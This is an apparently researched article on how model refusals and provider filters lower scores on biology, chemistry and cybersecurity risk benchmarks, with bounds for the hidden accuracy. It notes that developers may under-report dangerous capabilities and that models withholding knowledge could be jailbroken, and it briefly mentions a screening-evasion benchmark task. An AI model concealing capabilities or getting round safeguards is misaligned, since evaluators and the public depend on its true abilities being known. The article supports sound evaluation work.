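# How refusals lower language models' scores on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity tests

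## Tests of dangerous knowledge and the ways models decline them

A hazardous-domain benchmark is a fixed test of knowledge or skill in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity that could help someone cause serious harm. AI developers and outside evaluators give these tests to large language models to estimate how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a protected computer network. Developers also train their models to decline dangerous requests, and some run separate filters that stop such requests before an answer reaches the user. Test questions about pathogens or software flaws look much like these requests, so models decline some of them. A declined question usually scores zero, so a model's score can be lower than if it had tried every question.

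### Why the scores matter

The main worry in biology is that models could make rare skills common and so help novices, as Cai warned in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on the work of the independent evaluator SecureBio. In the worst case, a bad actor or a misaligned AI system could create a new pandemic. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported that within a year its models went from trailing world-class experts to comfortably beating them on a test of virology troubleshooting.

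Developers act on the scores through safety frameworks, which are policies that set capability thresholds and the protections each threshold calls for. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, starts from one such decision. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which it designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not shown that the model could do this, but it could no longer clearly rule it out. OpenAI took a similar precaution, according to its *ChatGPT agent* system card, by rating the model "High" in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

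Cybersecurity scores have had larger consequences. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of skill in Astra, its unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). The rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release, and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers. Anthropic responded to a similar problem by releasing one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks, and Claude Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners,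 without the relevant safeguards.

Regulators also read the results of these tests. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office a safety report before they put a model on the market, according to *The EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that the code also asks for test methods that minimise "under-elicitation". Under-elicitation occurs when results understate a model's real ability because the tester failed to draw it out.

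Both the Opus 4 decision and the first Astra announcement depended on whether the evidence could rule out a danger. A low score is the kind of evidence that would rule one out, but a model that declines the questions also gets a low score.

### Four kinds of test

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a widely used set of questions on hazardous knowledge, is multiple-choice, with four options per question and one right answer. A harmless question in this format would be "Which part of a cell releases most of its usable energy, the nucleus, the mitochondrion, the ribosome or the cell wall?" A program can grade the answers instantly, and a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

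Multiple-response questions ask for every right option. Suppose a class measures the acidity of pond water and gets a different reading each time. Which of these could explain it: nobody rinsed the probe between samples, the jars had lids of different colours, the samples stood open for different lengths of time, the meter's battery was running low? A model must pick the first, third and fourth and leave out the second. Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models (models whose files anyone may download), gives the scoring rule in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question i, and Ŝᵢ the set that the model selects, then over N questions

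accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ],

where the bracket counts 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Two right choices out of three earn nothing. Guessing hardly helps either, since ten statements allow 1,023 different selections.

Open-ended questions call for a written answer, which a grader checks against a rubric. For the question "Why does a cut apple turn brown, and why does lemon juice slow this down?", the rubric might require the answer to mention oxygen and acidity, and fail any answer that blames bacteria. SecureBio's World-Class Biology, a set of 96 research questions, uses lists of must-have and must-not-have points. When Reflection ran it, three language models graded each answer and the majority decided the grade.

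In an agent task, the model works through a problem with tools such as a command line, a programming language or web search. *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, a blog post from the biology software company LatchBio, gives a harmless example in which the agent had to count one person's structural variants, which are large changes in the DNA. The software's default cutoff was too low and let in many tiny changes, so the agent had to notice this and raise it. Such tasks can run for hours, and a refusal at any step may end the attempt.

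SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks models to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. SecureBio wrote it so that evaluators can use any of the three question formats, but recommends multiple-response, the hardest format for models.

### Epoch AI's review of the biology tests

Ho and Berg examined the biology evaluations of eight AI companies as of June 2025. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common sets were VCT, parts of WMDP, and parts of LAB-Bench, a broad test of research skills from the organisation FutureHouse. Ho and Berg thought VCT was by far the most informative because it tests practical know-how that people seldom write down. WMDP's questions often reminded them of a science quiz. In one part of LAB-Bench, the model must find artificial errors added to published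 protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct version.

By then, models had come close to the maximum score on most of the public tests except VCT. The private evaluations were hard to judge. In one Anthropic trial, the threshold for concern was five times a baseline of 25%, which would seem to require a score of 125%, and Anthropic did not state the range of the scale. Four of the eight companies had released no information on whether they had tested for biological risk.

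Sceptics of the risk object that building a weapon also takes hands-on skill and laboratory access, which text-based tests barely measure. Ho and Berg accepted part of this objection. They concluded that the tests made it plausible that models could help amateurs but didn't provide strong evidence of it, and that Anthropic's precaution was largely justified. They also pointed out that developers have an incentive to under-report dangerous skills or test too little for them, because high scores bring extra safety work.

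A poor score on these tests is normally good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a good score could mean many things. Refusals make poor scores less reliable as evidence, because a model may have the knowledge but decline to answer.

### How a model comes to decline

A model-level refusal is one that the model itself writes in its reply. It comes from training, and Reflection describes the steps for its model Beam. The company first showed a model its written safety policy together with a request, and collected several candidate answers with the reasoning behind each. A judge model discarded answers that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model rewrote the remaining reasoning to remove recitations of the policy, and Reflection trained on the results with the policy removed. Next came a round of reinforcement learning with five harmful tasks for every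 harmless one. A judge rewarded answering harmless requests and either refusing or "pivoting" on harmful ones. During this round the model refused more harmful requests but also answered fewer harmless ones, and a later stage of training partly reversed both changes.

An API-level block comes from a separate filter that the provider runs around the model. The API (application programming interface) is the channel through which programs send requests to a model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes such filters as smaller AI systems that detect a request for a restricted task or a harmful output. According to Anthropic's help pages, they also check the files, web pages and other material that the model reads, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block, which matters most in agent tasks. When LatchBio tested Claude Fable 5.1, most blocks on biosecurity tasks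 came almost immediately, which suggests a filter on the incoming request. On LatchBio's other biology tests, most blocks came after the model had started its analysis, typically after it had run several commands.

When a question is blocked, the provider may use a fallback, which passes the question to another, usually weaker, model to answer. Anthropic's own apps do this automatically, but an evaluator who uses the API gets no answer to a blocked question unless they turn the fallback on.

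### What the evaluator sees

The table draws on *Refusals and fallback*, an Anthropic guide for software developers, and on the traces that Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) used to sort biology agents' refusals in *BioSecBench-Refusal*.

| Event | Reply | Trace in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level refusal | A sentence or more declining the task | Usually none; the reply ends normally |
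| API-level block | Empty, cut short, or a fixed notice | At Anthropic, the stop reason "refusal", often with a category such as "bio" or "cyber" |
| Fallback | A full answer | The name of a different model |
| Partial refusal | Words of refusal together with some of the answer | Usually none |

Blocks are the easiest of these to count, provided that someone checks for them. Anthropic returns a blocked request as a successful response, not an error, so a simple grading script would record the empty reply as a wrong answer. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, a model's own refusal can have the same stop reason as a block, and the category field then shows which filter acted. That field is empty when a refusal fits no named category.

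A fallback is easy to miss because the user still gets an answer. After a conversation falls back, Anthropic may send its later requests directly to the substitute model for about an hour. Replies to those requests have no hand-off marker because no model declined them, so the switch is visible only in the model's name and the record of attempts.

Refusals in words have no standard marker, so evaluators have to look for them in the text. Wintermute and colleagues gave the full record of each run to a judge model. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of cybersecurity agents, used a list of phrases that express apology or inability or cite policy, and counted a match as a refusal only when the agent made no tool call in the same turn. The paper calls this method a heuristic.

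Partial refusals are hard to classify. In its assessment of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio found replies in which the model declined to recommend a tool for a dual-use purpose but then listed correct answers as general information. In some agent tasks, the model said it was refusing but kept working, and sometimes finished the task. On one task, every run contained a refusal statement, yet the model still scored points. SecureBio classed such runs as refusals and left them out of its corrected score. *Beyond Success Rate* counted a refusal on Cybench's attack challenges only if the attempt also failed. On BOTS v1, a defensive exercise, it flagged refusals anywhere in the record, even where the agent later earned points.

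Some kinds of test avoid this problem. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave protein-design prompts to many models, had several judges classify replies, and flagged those on which the judges disagreed. In 256 of the 257 flagged cases, the judges' most common verdict was still some form of refusal, so the disagreement was about the type of refusal. However, the study counted unresponsive replies as refusals. Its yes-or-no measure also suits written replies better than long agent runs, where a model can decline in one step and do the work in the next.

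### Cannot or will not

The way refusals are scored can greatly change a model's result, even on a test that isn't about weapons. The testing company Vals AI gave Claude Fable 5 the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, and the model's filter blocked many of them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports a score of 93.18% when a weaker Claude model answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Neither number measures Fable 5's own knowledge, since the higher one includes another model's answers and the lower one counts refusals as failures even where Fable 5 may have known the answer.

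If a model cannot answer the questions on a hazardous-domain benchmark, its developer can release it with light safeguards and test the next one. If the model has the dangerous knowledge but refuses to give it, safety depends on the training and filters holding up against people who try to get round them. The developer then has to attack its own safeguards to find the weak points, and guard the model's files, because anyone who obtains them can retrain the model and run it without the provider's filters. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the launch version of that OpenAI model refused a task on evading the screening of DNA orders, while a variant without filters or learned refusals set a record on the same task.

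For this reason, SecureBio asks developers for versions without filters or safety training, and discloses which versions it received. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities to avoid underestimating them. The Batch objects that a score obtained without the filters describes a product the public cannot reach. This is a good reason to report scores with and without the filters when assessing what customers receive, but it has less force when assessing what happens if the safeguards fail.

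Many published scores do not distinguish refusals from wrong answers. For example, Reflection rated Beam's effect as "Limited" in all four of its risk categories, including biological weapons, partly on the basis of three multiple-response biology tests scored this way. Refusals probably had little effect on the rating, since Beam refused few questions on the one knowledge test where Reflection counted them. On the three biology tests, Reflection did correct for another problem that could have led it to underestimate models, a stray dollar sign that some of them copied into their answers.

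## How refusals enter a score

When a refusal and a wrong answer both earn zero, how far refusals lower a score depends on the refusal rate r, the model's accuracy a on the questions it answered, and the accuracy b it would have had on the questions it refused. An evaluator who logs refusals can calculate r and a, but not b, because the model gave no answers to grade on the questions it refused.

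If a model refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share a of the rest right, its all-attempts score is (1 − r)a. If it had answered the refused questions and gotten a share b of them right, its score would have been higher by rb.

| Quantity | Formula | Observable? |
|---|---|---|
| All-attempts score | (1 − r)a | Yes |
| Answered-only score | a | Yes |
| Full-answer score | (1 − r)a + rb | No |
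| Score deflation (full-answer minus all-attempts) | rb | No |
| Re-scoring gap (answered-only minus all-attempts) | ra | Yes |

Published results fit these formulas. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model refused 17.4% of 1,273 medical licensing questions from MedQA and got 96.6% of the rest right. Multiplying 96.6% by the 82.6% of questions it answered gives 79.8%. The reported all-attempts score is 79.7%, and the difference is due to rounding. The formulas fit less closely on benchmarks that run each task several times and average the tasks' scores, because a task with one answered run then counts as much as a task with ten.

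The re-scoring gap is the number of points an evaluator adds to a model's score by leaving refusals out. Score deflation is the number of points the model loses by refusing. If the model refuses a fraction r of the questions, answers a fraction a of the rest correctly, and would have answered a fraction b of the refused questions correctly, the gap is ra and the deflation is rb, so they differ by r(a − b). The gap overstates the deflation if the refused questions were harder for the model than the answered ones, and understates it if they were easier. If the model refuses any questions, the two are equal only when a = b.

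A model can refuse many questions and lose little or nothing from its score. If it would have got every refused question wrong, b and the deflation are both zero.

### An invented test of 100 questions

Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 60 of the other 80 right. Its all-attempts score is 60%, its answered-only score is 75%, and the re-scoring gap is 15 points. The table gives the deflation for three possible values of b.

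| b | Right answers among the 20 refused | Full-answer score | Score deflation | Re-scoring gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6 | 66% | 6 points | 15 points |
| 0.75 | 15 | 75% | 15 points | 15 points |
| 0.95 | 19 | 79% | 19 points | 15 points |

The answered-only score is 9 points too high if b is 0.30 and 4 points too low if b is 0.95, so it is not an upper bound on the model's ability. The test log would look the same in all three cases.

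### Worst-case bounds

Even without any answers to grade, b must lie between 0 and 1. Putting these two values into the formula for the full-answer score gives

(1 − r)a ≤ full-answer score ≤ (1 − r)a + r.

The full-answer score therefore lies between the all-attempts score and that score plus the refusal rate. In the invented test, that range is 60% to 80%. This would rule out the danger if the developer's threshold for concern were 85%, but not if it were 70%, even though the published score of 60% is well below that.

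These limits are a case of a result about missing data that the economist Charles Manski published in 1989. Molinari (2020) explains the result with one of Manski's examples in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, a review of the field that grew out of it. Researchers interview a random sample of homeless people and want to know what share of them have a home six months later, but by then they can find only some of the sample. They can count how many of the people they find have homes, but the share among the rest could be anything from none to all. Replacing "found" with "answered" and "has a home" with "gives the right answer" produces the bounds above.

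The width of the interval equals the share of outcomes that are missing, which here is the refusal rate r. As Molinari stresses, more data of the same kind does not narrow it. If the invented test had 200 questions, the model would refuse about 40, and the interval would still be 20 points wide. Only a lower refusal rate or some evidence about the refused questions would narrow it.

Statisticians have disagreed about whether such wide intervals are worth reporting. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) recalls that Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similarly cautious treatment of survey non-response in 1954, but that Cochran later played it down because the possible errors were too large for the results to be useful. Manski argues that researchers should report a wide interval when their data support nothing narrower. He proposes a "Law of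 Decreasing Credibility", under which stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

Analysts usually get a single number by assuming that the data are "missing at random", meaning that whether an outcome is missing has nothing to do with what it would have been. For refusals, this means assuming a = b. An evaluator who treats the answered-only score as the model's true ability makes this assumption, often without stating it. Manski considers it rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, and Molinari notes that the observed data cannot refute it.

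A weaker version of the assumption is that the model would do as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered on the same topic. Suppose that in the invented test the model answered 60 questions on general biology, getting 48 right, and 20 on pathogens, getting 12 right, and that all 20 refusals were on pathogens. At the same 60% accuracy, it would have got 12 of the refused questions right, for a full-answer score of 72%. This is more plausible than 75%, which assumes that the model is as good at pathogens as at the whole mixture. It could still be wrong, because a filter may stop the more specialised pathogen questions and let the simple ones through.

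The best solution is to measure b. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran factual tests twice. In the first run, a model could decline to answer. In the second, they gave it only the questions it had declined and told it to answer them all. This works for a model that declines because it is unsure. But on a hazardous-domain benchmark, an evaluator usually needs a safeguards-off variant, which is a version of the model without its filters, its refusal training or both.

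### Why refused questions are not a random sample

Safety training and filters cause refusals based on a question's subject and wording, both of which can be related to its difficulty. The refused questions can therefore be harder or easier than the rest.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a SecureBio benchmark of three biology tasks for agents, is a case where the refused work was probably harder. Models refused most often on a task about evading the screening of DNA orders, and those that attempted it scored lowest there. They rarely refused a task about programming a laboratory robot. An answered-only score pooled across the three tasks would therefore rest mostly on the easier ones. Three models refused every attempt at the screening task, so they have no answered-only score on it, and their bounds run from 0% to 100%. Liu and colleagues mark a result as low-confidence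 when a model refused at least half of its attempts, and give it a stronger warning at 90%.

In agent tasks, length may have a similar effect. Suppose a filter has a 1% chance of stopping the model at each step. It would stop about 10% of ten-step tasks and 63% of hundred-step tasks. If longer tasks are also harder, the refused tasks would be harder on average, even though difficulty doesn't affect the filter directly.

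Models also decline harder questions because they are uncertain of the answers. Pan and colleagues used different instructions to make five models more or less cautious on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. All five had higher answered-only scores in their most cautious runs than in their least cautious ones, so the extra questions they declined were mostly ones they were likely to get wrong. These results are a poor guide to safety refusals, since a model can refuse a dangerous question even when it knows the answer.

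MedQA is closer to that situation. Fable 5 refused 222 questions and answered another 36 wrongly. Okonkwo and colleagues report that all three of their comparison models answered 215 of those 258 questions correctly. At least 179 of the 215 must be questions that Fable 5 refused, since it answered only 36 wrongly. Most of the refused questions were evidently not very hard, though this does not prove that Fable 5 would have answered them correctly.

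The refusals were also spread unevenly across the exam. Questions from Step 1, the basic science part that US medical students take first, made up 92.3% of the refusals but only 45.1% of the answered questions. On two other tests in the study, the share of Fable 5's misses that all the other models got right was much lower, at 34.6% and 13.0%. A value of b guessed from one test could therefore be badly wrong for another, even with the same model. In *BioSecBench-Function*, Wang, Xu and colleagues call refusals a confounder for this kind of reason, rather than a bias that a simple correction would remove.

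Blank answers cause the same difficulty in tests of people. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) analysed a test with sections on mathematics, logic and verbal comprehension. For a set of questions, mostly in mathematics, whether people responded depended significantly on their ability, and according to the paper, penalising a blank on those questions is reasonable. The link was weak in logic and verbal comprehension. Ignoring the blanks altogether changed the study's main conclusions about which ability group people belonged in.

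### How refusals can reverse a ranking

The model in the invented test, here called Y, can be compared with a model X that refuses nothing and gets 70 of the 100 questions right.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 0 | 20 |
| Right | 70 | 60 |
| All-attempts score | 70% | 60% |
| Answered-only score | 70% | 75% |
| Bounds on the full-answer score | 70% to 70% | 60% to 80% |

X leads by 10 points on the all-attempts score, and Y leads by 5 on the answered-only score. If both models tried every question, Y would outscore X only if it correctly answered more than 10 of the 20 questions it refused. The test results don't show whether it would, so they support neither ranking.

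One model is certain to rank above another only if its lower bound is higher than the other's upper bound. X would have ranked first with a score of 85% and second with a score of 55%, wherever Y's score fell between its bounds.

On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused almost no questions. Claude Opus 4 did better on the questions it answered, but SecureBio found that it had refused over 90% of the test. If it had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from below 10% to above 90%, so these results can't be used to rank the two models.

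Y's lead on the answered-only score may also come entirely from which questions it refused. Suppose that X correctly answered 62 of the 80 questions that Y attempted and 8 of the 20 that Y refused. On the 80 questions that both models answered, X leads by 62 to 60. Y's answered-only score is higher than X's only because it leaves out 20 questions that X mostly got wrong. Comparing models on the questions they all answered removes this distortion, but it doesn't measure performance on the rest, which may be the most dangerous questions on a hazardous-domain benchmark.

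*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts every non-answer as wrong so that all models have the same denominator and none can raise its apparent accuracy by skipping difficult items. This rule suits a licensing exam, which measures how many correct answers a model gives. On a test meant to rule out a danger, the cautious figure is the highest score consistent with the data, and this rule gives the lowest.

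### Guessing on multiple-choice questions

Refusing a question that a model cannot answer still lowers its score if a guess would have earned marks. On a multiple-choice test, a random guess always has a higher expected score than no answer, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out. With four options, a guess earns a quarter of a mark on average. If the invented test had this format, a model that knew none of the 20 refused answers would earn about 5 marks on average by guessing. Its deflation would therefore be about 5 points, even though the refusals hid no knowledge.

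To separate knowledge from luck, let k be the share of refused questions to which the model knows the answer, and suppose that it would guess blindly on the others. Then

b = k + (1 − k)/4.

If b is 0.75, k is two-thirds. Of the 15 points lost in the invented test, about 13 would come from knowledge the model withheld and about 2 from guesses it did not make. An evaluator who assumes that the model would do at least as well as chance can also raise the lower bound by r/4, here from 60% to 65%. A blind guess earns almost nothing on multiple-response questions, so neither adjustment matters much there.

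Refusals also make it harder to tell when a score reflects guessing. A score of 25% on a four-option test normally suggests that the model knows nothing about the subject. But a model that refused 70 of 100 questions and got 25 of the other 30 right would also score 25%, even though it was right on 83% of the questions it answered.

### Refusals that still earn credit

The formulas so far give every refusal a zero, but some graders award marks for partial refusals. Let p be the average credit on attempts the evaluator labelled as refusals. The raw score is then (1 − r)a + rp, the deflation falls to r(b − p), and the re-scoring gap becomes r(a − p). The gap is negative if the attempts labelled as refusals scored higher on average than the answered ones.

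If 4 of the 20 refusals in the invented test contain a correct answer and the grader accepts them, the raw score rises from 60% to 64%. With b at 0.75, refusals then lower the score by 11 points instead of 15. On several tasks of its protein-design benchmark ABLE, SecureBio reported a raw score higher than the share of attempts without a refusal. This is possible only when some refusals receive credit.

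An evaluator may also have the wrong value of r. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge in language models, used a list of phrases and a small judge model to detect refusals. Three people then checked 500 of the replies that the judge had labelled as refusals and found that 27.2% contained a substantive answer. At that rate, about 5 of the 20 refusals in the invented test would be answers. Grading them would lower the refusal rate to 15% and narrow the gap between the bounds from 20 points to 15. The error rate could be very different with a better judge or for replies on another subject.

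## Biology tests scored with and without the refused questions

An evaluator who logs refusals can score the same runs twice, first counting refusals as wrong and then leaving them out. Results published in 2026 allow this comparison for LatchBio's BioSecBench-Function and SecureBio's ABC-Bench, and a rougher one for SecureBio's sets of knowledge questions. The two scores are almost identical for some models and far apart for others, and which model ranks first depends on the score used.

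### What refusals cost on BioSecBench-Function

BioSecBench-Function, which LatchBio released in August 2026, tests whether AI agents can work out from experimental data what a virus, bacterium or toxin does. Eight specialists built its 111 tasks from published datasets. Fifty-six tasks concern viruses, 35 bacteria, 9 toxins and 11 other subjects. The agent gets data files and a question, but no internet access, so that it can't look up the original paper. A program checks its answer against the published data.

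In one task, the agent must decide whether to reject a candidate antibody because a variant of the COVID-19 virus might escape it. Three measurements show weak binding, and a fourth, of a different type, shows strong binding. The right answer is to wait for a confirming experiment, but nearly every agent rejected the antibody.

Wang and colleagues tested 22 configurations, each consisting of one model inside one agent program that supplies the model's tools and instructions. Each configuration attempted every task three times, for 333 runs per configuration and 7,326 in all. They classed each run as correct, incorrect or refused, and counted timeouts and unreadable answers as incorrect. If a filter blocked a single step but the agent still reached an answer, they graded the answer.

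On average, configurations got 37.6% of their answered runs right. Counting refusals as wrong lowered scores by an average of 7.0 points, with a range of 0 to 14.0 points across configurations. Wrong answers lowered scores more than refusals did, since about half of all runs ended in a wrong answer and about 20% ended in a refusal.

The averages hide large differences between providers. The gaps in this table are approximate, because they come from rounded scores.

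| Provider | Configurations | Refusal rate | Share of refusals that were API-level blocks | Mean re-scoring gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 31.4% | 99.4% | about 10 points |
| Anthropic | 7 | 24.6% | 100% | about 10 points |
| Google | 3 | 3.9% | 97.4% | about 2 points |
| xAI | 4 | 0.68% | 0% | under 1 point |

OpenAI's models refused more often than Anthropic's, but the gap between scores with and without the refused questions is about the same for both companies. This is because Anthropic's models were more accurate on the runs they answered, averaging about 42% compared with about 31% for OpenAI's. A model that mostly gives wrong answers gains few points when an evaluator excludes its refusals.

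The providers' filters caused 1,443 of the 1,458 refusals. The models themselves refused in the other 15 cases, nine of which involved xAI's models. The scores of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models thus fell mainly because of the filters, which are separate software that a provider can change without retraining the model.

Refusal rates also varied within a provider, by model and agent program. Anthropic's Opus 5 refused 17% of runs in Claude Code, the company's agent program, but 9% in another program, Mini-SWE-Agent. The older Opus 4.8 refused 35% in Claude Code and 31% in PI, a program that Wang and colleagues used with models from all four providers.

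### Which rankings survive the worst case

Opus 5 in Claude Code had the highest score when refused questions were excluded, 50.3%. Counting refusals as wrong lowered its score to 42.3% and put Grok 4.6 in xAI's Grok Build first, with 44.1%. Opus 4.8 in PI dropped from third to eleventh.

Neither order shows how the models would rank if they had answered every question. The worst-case bounds on a model's score run from its all-attempts score, if it would have got every refused question wrong, to that score plus its refusal rate, if it would have got them all right.

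| Configuration | Refused | All-attempts score | Answered-only score | Bounds on the full-answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, Grok Build | 0.6% | 44.1% | 44.1% | 44.1% to 44.7% |
| Opus 5, Claude Code | 17% | 42.3% | 50.3% | 42% to 59% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, PI | 3% | 40% | 42% | 40% to 43% |
| Opus 4.8, PI | 31% | 31% | 44.6% | 31% to 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, PI | 35% | 25% | 38% | 25% to 60% |

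Grok 4.6 falls inside the ranges of both Claude models, and those two ranges overlap. The bounds therefore settle no ranking among the three.

The published percentages can be used to estimate how many of its refused runs each Claude model would have had to get right to match Grok 4.6. Opus 5 got about 141 of its 333 runs right and refused 57, while Grok 4.6 got about 147 right and refused 2. Opus 5 would have been certain to finish ahead if it had got 9 of its refused runs right, or 16%. It got about half of its answered runs right, so it would probably have beaten Grok 4.6. The outcome for Opus 4.8 is much less clear. It got about 103 runs right and refused another 103, and it would have needed to get roughly 45 of those right, or 44%, to draw level. That is almost exactly its accuracy on the runs it answered.

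Some rankings hold however the refused questions are scored. Grok 4.6 in Grok Build scored above the upper bounds of the three other Grok configurations and all three Gemini configurations, none of which refused much. Opus 5 in Claude Code is certain to beat three of those six. Opus 4.8 in PI isn't certain to beat any of the other 21 configurations.

The bounds also don't place any OpenAI configuration below Grok 4.6 in Grok Build, not even GPT-5.6 Luna in PI, which came last on both scores. Luna refused 29% of its runs and got only a quarter of the rest right. To match Grok 4.6, it would have needed to get about nine in ten of the refused runs right, which is possible but hard to believe. A reader can confidently rank Luna below Grok 4.6 by assuming, for example, that a model would at most double its usual accuracy on the runs it refused.

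These ranges cover only the uncertainty that refusals create. A different choice of tasks would also change the scores. *BioSecBench-Surveillance*, by Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues, is a sister benchmark of 100 tasks on tracking pathogens through DNA and RNA sequencing. Its leading scores have 95% confidence intervals of about ten points on either side. On a test of this size, a two-point lead would mean little even if no model refused anything.

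### A score of 100% in one agent program and 58% in another

Thirteen of the BioSecBench-Function tasks concern transmissibility, or how readily a pathogen spreads. On these, Opus 4.8's answered-only score was 100% in PI and 58% in Claude Code, but its all-attempts scores were close, at 38% and 36%.

Thirteen tasks with three runs each make 39 runs, so the all-attempts scores correspond to 15 right answers in PI and 14 in Claude Code. In PI, the model got every graded run right, and refusals account for essentially all of the other 24 runs. In Claude Code, it attempted some of the tasks that it had refused in PI, and failed them. The model got only one more right answer in PI than in Claude Code, so its perfect score in PI came from refusing tasks that it would otherwise have got wrong.

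This comparison gives some rare evidence about the refused questions. Opus 4.8 seems to have answered in roughly 24 of the 39 runs in Claude Code, about nine more than in PI, but it got no more right answers. If it would have done as badly on those tasks in PI, the 62-point re-scoring gap there greatly overstates how much refusals lower the score. The evidence is partial because the model also refused in many Claude Code runs, and the agent program itself may affect how well a model works.

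Comparing topics, however, suggests that the refused tasks were easier than average, because refusals removed more tasks from the topic where models did best. Across all configurations, models scored highest on transmissibility, at 64.9% on the tasks they answered, and this score also fell the most when refusals counted as wrong, to 38.1%. On virulence and toxicity, the hardest of the named threats, the score fell only from 27.9% to 24.8%. Within transmissibility, though, refusals seem to have removed some of the harder tasks, at least for Opus 4.8. These effects work against each other, and the published scores don't show which is larger.

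The choice of score also changes which model appears more capable with transmissibility data. GPT-5.6 Sol in PI scored 92% on the runs it answered but 26% on all attempts. Grok 4.5, which refused nothing, scored 74% either way.

The fairest check would compare two models on the tasks that both answered. Outside readers can't do this, because Wang and colleagues withhold the exact breakdown of refusals by topic and organism as a biosecurity precaution. They offer it to qualified partners on request.

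### Models and human experts on ABC-Bench

Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times each on the three tasks of ABC-Bench, which SecureBio published in June 2026. In Fragment Design, the agent divides a DNA sequence into pieces that a commercial supplier could make and that would rejoin correctly. Screening Evasion is about getting past the checks on DNA orders. In Liquid Handling Robot, the agent writes a program that makes a laboratory robot assemble DNA. Each task has up to ten variants, called samples, and an answer earns partial credit for each criterion it meets.

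A sample counted as refused if the provider's API returned a refusal, or if the agent cited safety concerns and submitted only part of an answer or nothing. A language model searched the transcripts for cases of the second kind. The published scores leave out all refused samples.

The first three columns of figures below give refusal rates. The last column is the answered-only score on Fragment Design multiplied by the share of samples the model answered.

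| Model | Refused, Fragment Design | Refused, Screening Evasion | Refused, Robot | Answered-only score, Fragment Design | Approximate all-attempts score, Fragment Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 100% | 10% | 0.91 | 0.66 |
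| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 52% | 90% | 0% | 0.71 | 0.34 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored a perfect 1.00 on the Fragment Design samples it answered, the best result of the eight models. It refused 58% of the samples, so its score over all attempts would be about 0.42, which puts it sixth.

The products are approximations because they count every refused sample as zero, although some samples classed as refusals contained part of an answer and would have earned partial credit. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on Screening Evasion, the model partly or completely refused 23% of the samples but typically still submitted a partly correct answer for those samples. The Claude models' true all-attempts scores could therefore be somewhat higher than these products.

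Refusals also affect how the models compare with people. Liu and colleagues recruited biologists who had a doctorate or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming, and gave them up to five hours per task. The 12 who tried Fragment Design averaged 0.33, with a standard error of 0.12. Every model clearly beat the median expert on the samples it answered. With refused attempts included, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would score about the same as the human mean, and Claude Opus 4.6 would score less than one standard error above it.

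The human mean is a rough basis for comparison. The experts worked from an earlier version of the instructions with more hints, which should have helped them. But they also had to write a program for a job that many biologists would do with a dedicated design tool, and some lost marks through coding errors. Liu and colleagues suspect that the test understates what such experts can do.

Even so, the two scores suggest very different things about Claude Opus 4.6. A customer who gave the released model these tasks would get help on fewer than half of them, while someone who got past its safeguards might find that it far outperforms most of the experts. If it answered every sample, it could score anywhere from about 0.42 to 1.00. The evidence for the upper part of that range is its perfect record on the 42% of samples it answered.

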